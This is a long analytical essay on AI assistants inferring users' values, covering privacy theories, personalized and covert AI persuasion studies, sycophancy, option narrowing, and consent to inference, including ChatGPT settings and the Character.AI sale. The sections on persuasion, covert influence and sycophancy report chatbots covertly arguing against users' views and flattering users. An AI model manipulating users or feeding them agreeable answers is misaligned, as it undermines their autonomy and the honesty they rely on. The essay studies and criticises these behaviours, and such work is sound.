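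Rumbold and Wilson reply that many such inferences are unavoidable, and that in many other cases nobody has reason to think the fact is private. They accept that the remaining inferences infringe a right to privacy. If you know your sister is hiding something and you piece it together anyway, you infringe her right, though you might be justified in telling the family so that they can support her. This conclusion fits the ordinary norm against prying. They quote Jane Jacobs's description of Joe Cornacchia, a New York delicatessen owner who looked after his neighbors' keys. People trusted him partly because he considered it no concern of his whom they let into their homes, or why.

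Target was less like Cornacchia when it identified pregnant customers and, as Holder (2020) recounts, estimated their due dates to time its coupons. Defenders of a right against inference point to several differences between Target's inferences and a shopkeeper's guess, but these differences don't all support the same conclusion.

Scale is the most obvious difference, but perhaps the least helpful for deciding whether an inference wrongs someone. Mainz denies that it matters in principle, and a million innocent inferences about a million people don't add up to a wrong against Mara. Scale does make any later harm larger and harder to escape, since she can change shops more easily than she can avoid every company that profiles its customers. Permanence is mainly an objection to keeping an inference, because a stored record can follow Mara for years, whereas a shopkeeper forgets or notices that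 she has changed.

The relationship is also lopsided. When a friend draws a conclusion about Mara, she can often see it in the friend's face, argue with it, and draw her own conclusions about the friend. She can do none of this with a profile she doesn't know exists. Munch discusses James Rachels's view that certain relationships entitle people to know things about us, as a doctor is entitled to know about a patient's health. Friendship gives Mara's friends some entitlement to understand her, but having an account with a software company doesn't obviously entitle the company to the same, unless she has asked its assistant for help that requires such understanding.

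Control over self-presentation bears most directly on the inference itself. Mara knows roughly what a friend will infer from a canceled dinner, so she can decide whether to explain. But she doesn't know what a model will infer from her coffee, her spelling or a fondness for curly fries, so she can't manage the impression they create. This gives her a complaint against a hidden inference even if it is accurate and harmless. The complaint is weaker if the assistant shows her the inference when it records it and lets her reject it.

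### False inferences

Suppose the line is wrong, because Mara dropped the course after reading bad reviews. On the epistemic account she has lost no privacy, since nobody has learned anything. Mainz finds it strange to think a false belief about someone could violate their right to privacy. If the company has wronged her, it must have done so in another way.

The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that a belief can wrong the person it is about, which they call doxastic wronging. In their example, a recovering alcoholic stays sober at a reception where a colleague spills wine on them. At home, their spouse smells the wine and concludes that they have relapsed. The alcoholic seems to have a complaint about the belief even before the spouse acts on it. Basu goes further in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), arguing that a waiter who concludes from a customer's race that they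 will tip badly wrongs that customer, even if the statistics support the belief and it is true.

Critics reply that people can't choose their beliefs, so they can't owe it to anyone not to have them. Munch argues that privacy can sometimes require us to suspend judgment about others, but admits that this depends on our having enough direct control over what we believe. Software avoids this problem because developers can choose what it stores. But the spouse's belief hurts because it comes from someone whose trust matters. Mara has no such relationship with a database, so it is doubtful that its contents can insult her in the same way.

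Two other explanations apply better here. Liu and Liang (2020), in *What it means to respect individuality*, defend the idea that judging someone purely by statistics about their group fails to respect them as an individual. Jorgensen, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical and Individualized Evidence*, argues that relying on group statistics exposes the group's members to new risks, while evidence from a person's own voluntary behavior can lower the stakes. An assistant that concludes Mara isn't ambitious because of her budget has at least considered something she chose. If it reaches the same conclusion because she is a woman who writes warmly about her parents, it will make the same mistake about many other women.

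A false inference can also reduce Mara's privacy later. If the assistant records that religion doesn't matter to her, she can correct it only by disclosing that it does. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) calls inferences the least protected type of data in data protection law, and some legal scholars have proposed a right to reasonable inferences in response.

### Being told what one values

True inferences may threaten a person's authority to say what they care about. Schneier, in *Another Perspective on the Value of Privacy*, quotes an argument that an autonomous person must be capable of privileged access to their own hopes, dreams, beliefs and fears. Its example is a telepath who knows all of someone's thoughts, conscious and unconscious, in as much detail as they do. No current system knows nearly that much, but people may defer to one anyway, as a participant in the study by Yun and colleagues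 did on national security.

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), argues that privacy should protect what can't be computed about a person. She doesn't reject machine learning, but she wants the people it affects to be able to examine and contest how it models them, so that no single computation defines who they are. For Mara, this might mean seeing that the same month also supports the inferences "puts family first while her father is ill" and "didn't think much of that course".

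One reply draws on Menges's point that people can be unaware of what they most deeply want, and sometimes need years of psychotherapy to find out. If a therapist or an old friend can help Mara see that she has been living for her parents' approval, an assistant might too. But when she asks herself whether family should come before her career, she is making a decision as well as trying to predict what she will do, and an assistant can't make that decision for her from last month's budget. It respects this if it presents its conclusion as a description of her past behavior that she is free to disown.

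### When respect requires inference

An assistant that refused to form any view of what Mara cares about would often serve her badly, and it might also respect her autonomy less. Suppose she tells it to sort out her calendar for the week with both the deadline and the visit to her father. Without any idea of her priorities, it has to use a default, perhaps that deadlines come before social plans, which reflects the designers' ranking of values. An assistant that remembers how she handled earlier weeks can follow her own priorities, keep the visit and schedule the work to start early.

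Professional duties support the same conclusion. Mainz notes that a doctor with a duty to treat a patient also has a duty to form a belief about what is wrong with them. Someone who agrees to act on Mara's behalf plausibly takes on a similar duty to work out what she would want.

How far this argument goes depends on what autonomy requires. Menges uses the philosopher David Enoch's distinction between two kinds of control, sovereignty and non-alienation. Sovereignty means having the last word. A person has non-alienation when what happens reflects what they care about, as when someone buys a bicycle because they love exercise and not because health radicals brainwashed them. If the assistant protects the visit without asking, Mara gets non-alienation without sovereignty. If it asks her about every appointment, she has sovereignty but has to do much of the work herself.

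On Menges's non-alienation account of privacy, a flow of personal information respects someone's privacy if it expresses and doesn't conflict with their "deep self", the things they stably want for their own sake. Menges can therefore tell his three-year-old daughter's grandfather that she has chickenpox, because she loves being nursed by her grandfather, although she has never reflected on this wish. Similarly, an assistant could use what it has understood about Mara to give her help she deeply wants.

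But Mara is not a three-year-old, and another of Menges's examples limits the argument. Yella wants to fight discrimination by being open about her homosexuality, but she also wants to avoid being discriminated against. A friend who tells others would serve one desire and frustrate the other, and Menges thinks the friend would infringe her privacy. Inferences about values are most useful when values conflict, but that is also when acting on an inference without asking is riskiest. The assistant can usually ask one short question, such as whether to protect the visit or the deadline, though it needs some understanding of Mara to know that this is the question to ask.

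The argument from autonomy supports inferences that help the assistant do what Mara has asked, and it is a reason against a blanket ban. It doesn't justify keeping a conclusion after the task is over or passing it to an advertiser.

### Where the positions agree and divide

If the company broke into Mara's private email to find out what she values, all of these philosophers could object. Thomson would point to her rights over her property, Mainz to the way the company got the information, and Rumbold and Wilson to what she meant to keep private. They could all accept the inference if Mara instead pasted in her budget and asked what it suggested about her priorities. Even a strong believer in control would have no complaint, because Mara chose to have the question answered.

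These accounts disagree about cases where a person freely shares her messages but not the conclusion drawn from them. Suppose a company's AI assistant infers from a user's late-night edits and a question about notice periods that she wants to leave her job, which she has told nobody. Rumbold and Wilson would say that the company infringes her right to privacy, since anyone could guess that she wants this kept quiet. Mainz would see no violation, provided the company obtained the messages fairly. An access theorist would say that it depends on whether anyone reads the conclusion.

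Mara mentions the newspaper her father reads and the party his friends support, and the assistant infers his politics. He hasn't sent the company any data or agreed to anything. Mainz considers such inferences about third parties no worse than those acquaintances make, while Rumbold and Wilson would ask whether her father keeps his politics to himself. The argument from autonomy is of little help here because the assistant isn't working for him.

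The line about family and career is a milder case than the other two. Mara might not mind if others knew it, and it could help the assistant plan her week. Her strongest complaint is that the company drew a conclusion about her that she couldn't have foreseen, and that it didn't tell her. Mainz would answer that this gives her a reason to want better notice, but doesn't show that the company violated her right to privacy.

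## How knowledge of a person's values can be used to influence them

Suppose the company behind Mara's assistant also sells rail passes, and its software writes her an ad based on the line "puts family above career". It could tell her that a pass costs $60 a month and pays for itself after two visits to her parents. Or it could wait until she has had a difficult call with her father, then ask how many more summers she expects to have with him. Both messages use the same inferred value, and either might sell her a pass.

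### Persuasion and manipulation

The first message is persuasion, because it offers Mara a reason that she can check and reject. The second is closer to manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Mara can't see that the software asked about her father because she was upset. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the same authors, cites journalists' discovery that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure".

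Caring about her family is a good reason for Mara to buy the pass if she would use it, and a friend might well point this out. The second message exploits her guilt, which could stop her from working out whether the pass is worth the money. An advertisement based on a secret profile can therefore be persuasion, even if Mara has a separate complaint about the profile. EU law, which bans some manipulative AI, has to draw a similar line between persuasion and manipulation.

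Manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues consider the harm to autonomy deeper. If Mara buys the pass because the software deliberately made her feel guilty, her decision doesn't follow from reasons she accepts.

### From a profile to a changed choice

To use a value profile to change what someone does, a system has to identify a value correctly and write a message that fits it, and the message has to persuade the person. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, explain that before language models, software could estimate people's traits from their digital records, but people had to write the messages. Language models removed most of that work.

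Mistakes in people's profiles can cancel out the benefit of tailoring appeals to their values. Suppose a generic appeal persuades 10 people in 100, an appeal to a value they hold persuades 12, and an appeal to a value they don't hold persuades 8. If the profiles are right for three people in four, tailored appeals persuade 11 in 100. If they are right for only half, tailored appeals persuade 10, no more than the generic appeal. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that donation appeals tailored to the wrong profile consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies.

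Inferring a person's values more accurately should make it easier to persuade them. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) tested how well language models could persuade simulated clients defined by written profiles. When the models couldn't see the profile, a second system that inferred it from the conversation significantly improved their results. Real people are likely to be less predictable than these simulated clients.

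### Ads and speeches matched to a profile

Matz and colleagues ran seven studies with a total of 1,788 participants, using early versions of ChatGPT. The study most closely related to values tested moral foundations, five concerns (loyalty, care, fairness, purity and authority) that people weigh differently when they judge right and wrong. ChatGPT wrote five short speeches in favor of climate action, one for each foundation, and 192 people divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found each one. People who cared more about fairness, authority or loyalty gave more points to the matching speech, with standardized effects of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.17. The effect was not significant for care or purity.

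This shows which speech people preferred, but not whether any speech changed their minds about the climate. It also compares matched speeches with mismatched ones, so the difference could arise because a poor match puts people off. The last study addressed the second problem by comparing personalized advertisements with generic ones. The researchers already knew the personalities of the 297 participants, and ChatGPT wrote each one an advertisement based on their most distinctive trait. Among people seeing their first advertisement for a weekend in Rome, those shown a personalized one said they would pay $117 more on average than those shown a generic one. For Nike sneakers, the difference was about $5 and not statistically significant.

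Matz and colleagues tested 33 effects across all seven studies and found 20 to be significant. The effects were generally weaker for what people said they would pay than for how persuasive they found a message, and nobody had to buy anything.

### Debates against GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested personalized persuasion in live debates. They assigned 900 people a topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Half of the opponents received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

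Participants who debated GPT-4 with the six facts had 81.2 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than those who debated a human without the facts. When GPT-4 and the human differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. Human opponents did no better when they received the facts.

The 81.2 percent combines the effect of the personal information with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so GPT-4's odds were about 49 percent higher with the information than without it. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, but the *Author Correction* (2026) reports a calculation error, and the difference is no longer significant. The confidence interval runs from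 2.9 percent lower odds to 127.6 percent higher, so the six facts may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still repeats the larger number, 81.2 percent, as the gain over a persuader without personal data, but doesn't mention that this persuader was human.

### Political conversations with 76,977 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study, found a small but clear effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations in which the model tried to persuade lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

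To personalize the conversations, the researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and their written explanation of it. They trained other models on such explanations and nine demographic and political facts, or used this information to select the reply most likely to persuade the participant. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1 point.

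Other changes had larger effects. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Telling a model to use moral reframing, or arguing from moral values the listener holds, worked worse than the basic instruction. The emphasis on facts also reduced accuracy. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 percent of its claims with the facts instruction and 78 percent with other instructions. A false claim can distort a person's decision even if the system knows nothing about that person.

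### Why the results differ

| Study | What the system knew | Format | Effect of personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last study | One personality trait | One short advertisement | $117 more for a trip to Rome; no clear effect for sneakers |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Ten-minute debate | 49 percent higher odds, not statistically significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The person's opinion and reasons, in some cases with nine other facts | Nine-minute conversation | 0.43 points out of 100 |

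All three rows compare an AI system that had personal information with one that didn't. Headline figures often compare personalized AI with something else, such as a mismatched message or a human opponent, which can make personalization look more powerful.

The type of information may also matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring a message to someone's demographics shouldn't help if the person doesn't find them important, and that personality or moral foundations are a better basis. By this reasoning, a line about Mara's values should help a persuader more than her age would. But the participants in the political study had explained their opinions in their own words, which probably revealed some of their values, and the models gained little from it.

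The format is another possible explanation. Someone who reads an advertisement can't reply to it, so the writer has to know beforehand what the reader cares about. In a conversation, people mention what matters to them and the system can respond, so a stored profile adds less. Conversation is also more persuasive to begin with. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model shifted people's views 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message from it.

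Until recently, few studies had examined how AI can use a person's values to influence them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalized the AI's messages. A newer paper, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, asked participants to describe an important personal value and tailored persuasive texts to their answers. But every persuasive text was personalized and the control group read neutral texts, so the design can't show how much knowing a participant's value added to the persuasion.

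*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) estimated people's real values from a survey, then had either OpenAI's o3 model or a human try to persuade them to support a proposal. The model succeeded more often than the humans, but that could reflect its general skill at arguing. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) studied a Reddit forum where users publicly credit comments that changed their view. Its result fits the idea that appealing to shared values persuades people, but people who already share values may find it easier to agree. A better test would give the same model accurate value profiles for some people but not others, then compare the two groups' choices.

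### Covert influence in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a system that openly argued for one side. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to what people fear from personal assistants. They built a chatbot for everyday use, recruited 3,160 registered voters, and asked those who already used AI to bring a file of their preferences from their previous assistant. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

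Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used an ordinary version of the chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The covert version had few opportunities to persuade, since 40 percent of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. If the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, their opinions still moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), instructing shopping chatbots to hide their purpose also made them less persuasive, reducing their success rate by 20.5 percentage points, to 40.7 percent.

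A much smaller experiment suggests that hidden information about a person's current state might help a persuader. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to infer how they felt and adapt to it. Before participants learned of this, they rated the sensing chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Over the whole study, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. But the ordinary chatbot lacked the instructions as well as the data, and the sensing chatbot asked fewer questions, so it isn't clear what made the difference.

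A chatbot can shift people's values even when nobody intends it to. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 US adults advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any values. Others read a fixed AI-written text. On a Schwartz values questionnaire immediately afterward, those who had talked with a chatbot gave relatively more weight to personal goals and less to social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. An assistant that inferred a person's values from such a conversation might partly be recording its own influence.

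### What weak persuasion would mean for autonomy

If these results hold up, a company that knows Mara puts family first gains little extra power over her political opinions. Keeping her profile from the company would also do little to protect her from AI persuasion, because a single open conversation can move people considerably without a profile. Velez and colleagues estimate that their open conversation would shift a vote on basic income by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the eight weeks of covert persuasion. The 1-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the shift were real, it would barely affect any one voter's autonomy, but it would amount to 10,000 votes in every million.

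The evidence is weaker on manipulation as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it. The large experiments tested arguments about public policy, not sales pitches that exploited someone's guilt or loneliness, which would be hard to justify ethically. Even if the average effect is small, the effect on a few people at a bad moment could be large. And even a failed attempt at manipulation might wrong Mara, because the company would have used her feelings about her father to try to make a sale.

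Personalization could also change how people relate to an assistant without making its arguments stronger. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Giving the chatbot a summary of earlier conversations or of a long personal survey didn't make people feel closer to it or accept impossible suggestions from it more often. But the number of personal details people shared rose slightly faster when the chatbot had the summary of earlier conversations. An assistant that uses a profile may therefore collect more personal details to add to it.

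### Sycophancy

An assistant can also use a profile to tell someone what they want to hear, a tendency of AI systems called sycophancy. If Mara asks whether she was right to drop the evening course, an assistant that has inferred her priorities might praise her devotion to her family and leave out what the course could have done for her. An experiment that measures changes of opinion could miss this influence, because Mara would hold the same opinion more firmly.

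Akbulut and colleagues cite research that found that language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, and that such advice made users less inclined to act considerately in conflicts. The research doesn't establish that value profiles make sycophancy worse, but the concern is reasonable because a profile lets the assistant guess which answer Mara would like before she has given an opinion. If the profile is wrong, the assistant's agreement could mislead her about herself, as a fluent explanation misled the participant who came to doubt his own survey answer.

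An assistant can avoid this without ignoring her values. It could accept that she puts family first and still tell her that the course has an online version, or that her father might not want her to give it up. Respecting someone's aims doesn't require withholding unwelcome facts about how to achieve them.

### Narrowing of options

Suppose the assistant concludes that Mara isn't interested in evening courses and stops mentioning them. She then signs up for none, and the assistant becomes more confident in its conclusion. But she hasn't refused any courses, because the assistant hasn't offered her any. Similarly, her purchases of fair-trade coffee weren't evidence of her preferences when the shop sold no other kind. If she would have accepted one course in five, the assistant can't discover this without offering some.

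*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* contrasts this kind of filtering with older worries about search rankings. A chatbot combines its sources into a single account, adapts it to what it knows about the user and suggests a next step. Its omissions are harder to inspect than the order of search results. Mara can scroll to the second page of a search, but if a chatbot leaves out a course, she may not know to ask about it.

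Every useful assistant has to leave things out, and Mara might be glad not to hear about courses in a month when her father is ill. The effect on her autonomy depends largely on whether she knows about the filter and can turn it off. An assistant could also occasionally offer an option that doesn't fit her profile, which would give her a real choice and test whether the inference still holds.

### Penalties from employers and states

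An employer that obtains the line about Mara can give the promotion to someone else without having to persuade her of anything, and she may never find out why. Even weak inferences can cause this harm. If an employer used a score as weak as the one in the earlier advertising example to reject the third of applicants who seemed most devoted to family, it would be wrong about roughly half of those it rejected. A more accurate score would reduce these errors, but it would also more reliably penalize applicants who are devoted to family, as they are entitled to be.

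States can impose heavier penalties, and people have fewer ways to avoid them. A government that infers disloyalty from a person's messages, or from the brain responses Farahany warns about, could deny that person a job or detain them without changing what they believe. People who expect this have a reason to hide their values. Mara might stop asking her assistant about visits to her father if she thought her manager could see what it inferred, and she would then lose the help the inference was meant to make possible.

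## How consent to inference works and where it fails

Consent is supposed to let people choose how inferences about them are used and who sees them. With that choice, Mara could let her assistant use what it infers about her but keep those inferences from her manager, and she wouldn't have to hide how much the visits to her father matter. Consent is valid only if a competent person receives the relevant information, understands it, agrees voluntarily and can withdraw later. A surgeon can meet these conditions by describing an operation beforehand, but an AI company has more trouble because nobody knows what the assistant will conclude from Mara's messages until it has read them.

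### Predicting what a model will infer

*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can anticipate such conclusions. Each of 240 US adults read four short synthetic comments. From each comment, a language model could infer one of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute. They then learned which one it could infer and tried to rewrite the comment to hide that attribute while keeping the comment's meaning.

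On average, participants recognized 48 percent of the attributes that a model could infer. Someone answering at random would have recognized 40 percent, because two of the five points on the scale counted as a yes. Fourteen percent of participants missed all four attributes, about the same share as would be expected from guessing. Participants recognized location most often (67 percent) and occupation least often (21 percent). In one comment, someone mentioned getting more respect for driving people around, and the model inferred that they drove a taxi. People who used chatbots daily did no better than people who rarely used them.

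Only 28 percent of the participants' rewrites blocked the inference, compared with 50 percent of ChatGPT's. Participants mostly paraphrased, which tended to leave the clue in place. Vaguer wording worked better. One comment described a ghost in the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace", but the model could still infer the city. A participant blocked the inference by calling the palace a "local ghost story spot" and removing most of the royal details.

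The participants hadn't written the comments themselves, and the survey had already prompted them to look for clues. Someone writing a sick note would probably notice fewer. Values may also be harder to hide than the attributes in this study. The evidence that Mara puts family first is spread over a month of requests, so rewriting any one of them wouldn't remove it.

Her consent may still be valid. Patients agree to anesthesia without knowing how it works, and Bromwich and Millum accept consent without full understanding. By the same reasoning, Mara doesn't have to predict each inference, but she does need to know what kinds of conclusions the company draws and what it does with them. "We use your chats to personalize your experience" is too vague. She could accept or refuse based on a description such as "we estimate what matters to you, possibly including your religion and politics, and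 use it to choose ads".

### ChatGPT's settings

ChatGPT's settings are an example of what a provider discloses and lets users refuse. The table summarizes the main choices in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and *Ads in ChatGPT*. Not every user has all of these choices.

| What a user turns off | What continues |
|---|---|
| Memory | Past chats remain, and OpenAI may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations |
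| Use of past chats to personalize answers | Past chats and saved memories remain |
| Personalized ads | Ads appear, based on the current chat |
| Use of past chats and memory for ads | Ads appear, based more on the current chat |
| All ads, without paying | The user gets fewer messages and loses tools such as image generation |

OpenAI trains on chats from personal accounts unless users turn this off, but it doesn't train on business customers' content by default. It also doesn't train on the pages that people visit in its Atlas browser unless they turn this on.

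Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and they can sometimes see which past chats or files contributed to an answer. But OpenAI warns that both the summary and the list of sources may be incomplete. None of these controls separates what Mara told ChatGPT from what it concluded about her, so she can't let it remember her parents' town while forbidding it to estimate how she ranks family and career.

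OpenAI doesn't give advertisers anyone's chats or memories, only totals such as views and clicks. A rail company therefore can't read that Mara puts family first, but it can still benefit if the ad system uses that conclusion to choose who sees the company's ad. Mara might want to refuse that use too, and a promise not to share the inference doesn't cover it. OpenAI also keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics, but a difficult call with her father isn't clearly any of these.

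### Free choice and competence

Users who choose the free version without ads get fewer messages and tools. OpenAI doesn't owe anyone a free chatbot, so this is more like an offer than a threat, and Mara could reasonably accept ads instead. Her choice would be less free if her employer required her to use the assistant and chose the settings.

A default is a weaker basis for consent than a choice between two offers. *Hoovered up as a data point*, by Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, surveyed 211 UK chatbot users. Seven percent had opted out of training, and only 29 percent had known that they could. For the other 71 percent, leaving the setting on can't have been a decision to allow training. Few users learn about such options from the official documents. About 24 percent of the UK participants had read the privacy policy of a chatbot they used. *From Awareness to Practice*, by Gumusel,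 Yan and Otenen, surveyed 267 US users and also found that they read these policies sparingly.

Many of these people might have agreed if asked. Most of the UK participants who knew about the opt-out hadn't used it, and 74 percent of all participants were at most slightly concerned about training. But people may care less about training a general model than about a stored description of themselves, so their lack of concern about training isn't permission to store such a description.

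Children may not be competent to consent to personalized advertising. To protect them, OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. It identifies some of these accounts by estimating age from signs such as when the person uses ChatGPT and what they talk about, because a 14-year-old who is asked their age can claim to be 20.

### Deleting a chat without deleting the conclusion

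Deleting a chat in ChatGPT doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. OpenAI tells users to delete both, and to remove the information from any files or connected apps that contain it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source.

Mara might instead delete the conclusion but keep her chats. If she turned memory off and later turned it on again, ChatGPT could form new memories from the same chats. To be sure that "puts family above career" didn't return, she would have to find every message that supports it, including the budget and the note to her father. If she is willing to lose everything ChatGPT has derived from her past chats, she can simply turn off its use of chat history, which schedules all of this information for deletion within 30 days.

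Training is harder to undo. Opting out keeps a person's chats out of future training, but the model retains the patterns it has already learned. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 36 percent of participants thought that opting out would remove those patterns, and almost half thought that deleting their chats would do so within days. According to the paper, a company would have to retrain the model from scratch or use "unlearning" methods, which no company had widely adopted for large language models. Anyone who shared their chats because they believed they could withdraw them later did not agree to the model keeping what it had learned from them.

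The stored line about Mara describes one identifiable person, which the patterns left in a model rarely do. A company can also delete that line much more easily than it can retrain a model, so it has less excuse for keeping the line after she withdraws consent.

### The sale of Character.AI

A company can also change hands after its users have agreed to its terms. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with artificial characters, went bankrupt in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company called Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of over $32 million. The sale includes users' accounts and chat histories, except those of users under 18. It still needs court approval, and the hearing is on December 7 and 8.

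*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the proposed sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, and that California's attorney general accused the company of breaking a promise not to sell users' data. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the terms before the auction. The proposed sale also included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. These users chose what to write in their chats, but they might never have known that the scores existed.

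Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer. The new owner will run the same service, and users will keep their characters and conversations. This argument is serious, because most patients would want their records to go to the next doctor when their own doctor retires and sells the practice, and many Character.AI users would be upset to lose years of chats. On Nissenbaum's theory, the information and its subject stay the same, and only the recipient changes.

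A doctor who takes over a patient's records owes the same confidentiality as the previous doctor, but a company that buys chat records may not. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, before the auction raised the price. The contract required a court order allowing the chats to move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's privacy assurances would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer didn't commit to any privacy rules to replace them. The December announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but a statement of intent is weaker than a duty that users could enforce.

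Users also could not judge this recipient when they signed up. Hong notes that the buyer came into existence on November 13, the day before Character.AI selected it as the initial bidder, and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential.

Consent can plausibly pass to a successor that runs the same service under the same promises. It doesn't extend to a buyer who is free to drop those promises, draw new conclusions from old chats or resell them. Giving users clear notice and time to delete their data before the sale closes would help, though many inactive users would miss the notice. The exclusion of under-18s may also leave a gap, because some users who wrote chats as minors are now adults, and the states objected to the sale of those chats too.

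### One person's consent and other people's privacy

Mara's father never agreed to the assistant's terms, but her messages mention his health, his newspaper and his friends. In *Privacy Dependencies* (2020), Solon Barocas and Karen Levy describe three ways one person's privacy depends on what others do. The first is through social ties, as with Mara and her father. The other two are through similarities and differences between people, which can affect someone no user has ever mentioned.

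Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of similarity earlier, in the 2014 essay *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, and called it the "tyranny of the minority". If a small share of people disclose a trait, a company can learn which behavior goes with it and then infer the trait in everyone else. Barocas and Nissenbaum cite research on Facebook in which an attribute could be inferred for other users once as few as 20 percent had revealed it. The study of Facebook Likes relied on the same effect.

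When some people gain by sharing what an AI has inferred about them, other people's refusal to share can become evidence against them. Suppose Mara's employer invites staff to share a "career commitment" score that their assistants have calculated. People with high scores gain by sharing them, so the manager assumes that those who refuse have low scores. People with middling scores then share theirs to avoid being taken for low scorers, and the manager assumes even lower scores for those who still refuse. Each person who shares a score does so willingly, but together they leave Mara little freedom to refuse.

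Better consent forms can't solve this, because the people who lose privacy don't fill them in. A rule against using such scores for promotions would protect Mara whether or not her colleagues share theirs. But the assistant can't help her write to her father without some information about him. It could use that information to word the message without storing any conclusion about his politics.

### What people accept

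Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Participants were more interested than upset, with average ratings of 4.33 out of 5 for interest and 1.67 for upset. One compared the experience to reading a journal. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, for which comfort averaged 1.74 out of 5. Comfort averaged 3.17 for inferences that were intrusive but not surprising, although there were only 12 of these. This suggests that telling people what to expect could prevent some of the discomfort.

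Participants didn't accept every inference they considered accurate. They thought 23 of these 166 inferences weren't useful for the system to know. They were also less comfortable letting the platform use inferences about relationships (3.11) than about interests (4.17), and less comfortable still letting advertisers use inferences about relationships (2.09). The line about Mara's family would fall into the more sensitive relationship category.

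These participants had agreed to the analysis, and the researchers collected only the inferences that participants chose to share. The participants' curiosity is good evidence that people may enjoy seeing what a model infers about them, but weaker evidence that they would accept a hidden profile.

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues asked 300 US ChatGPT users about sharing the chats themselves. Of these users, 82 percent called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents rated the conversations as more sensitive than their religious or political views. Yet 47 percent had discussed health with ChatGPT, and 35 percent had discussed their finances.

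Each participant then judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their chats with an outside organization. The researchers randomly varied details such as the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had given permission. The average appropriateness rating was 37.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings were about 4 points lower when nobody had told the user about the data collection than when someone had asked for consent in advance. When users were told but not asked, ratings were only 0.4 points lower than when they were asked, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants disliked secret data collection, but the result doesn't show that they preferred being asked for consent over only being told.

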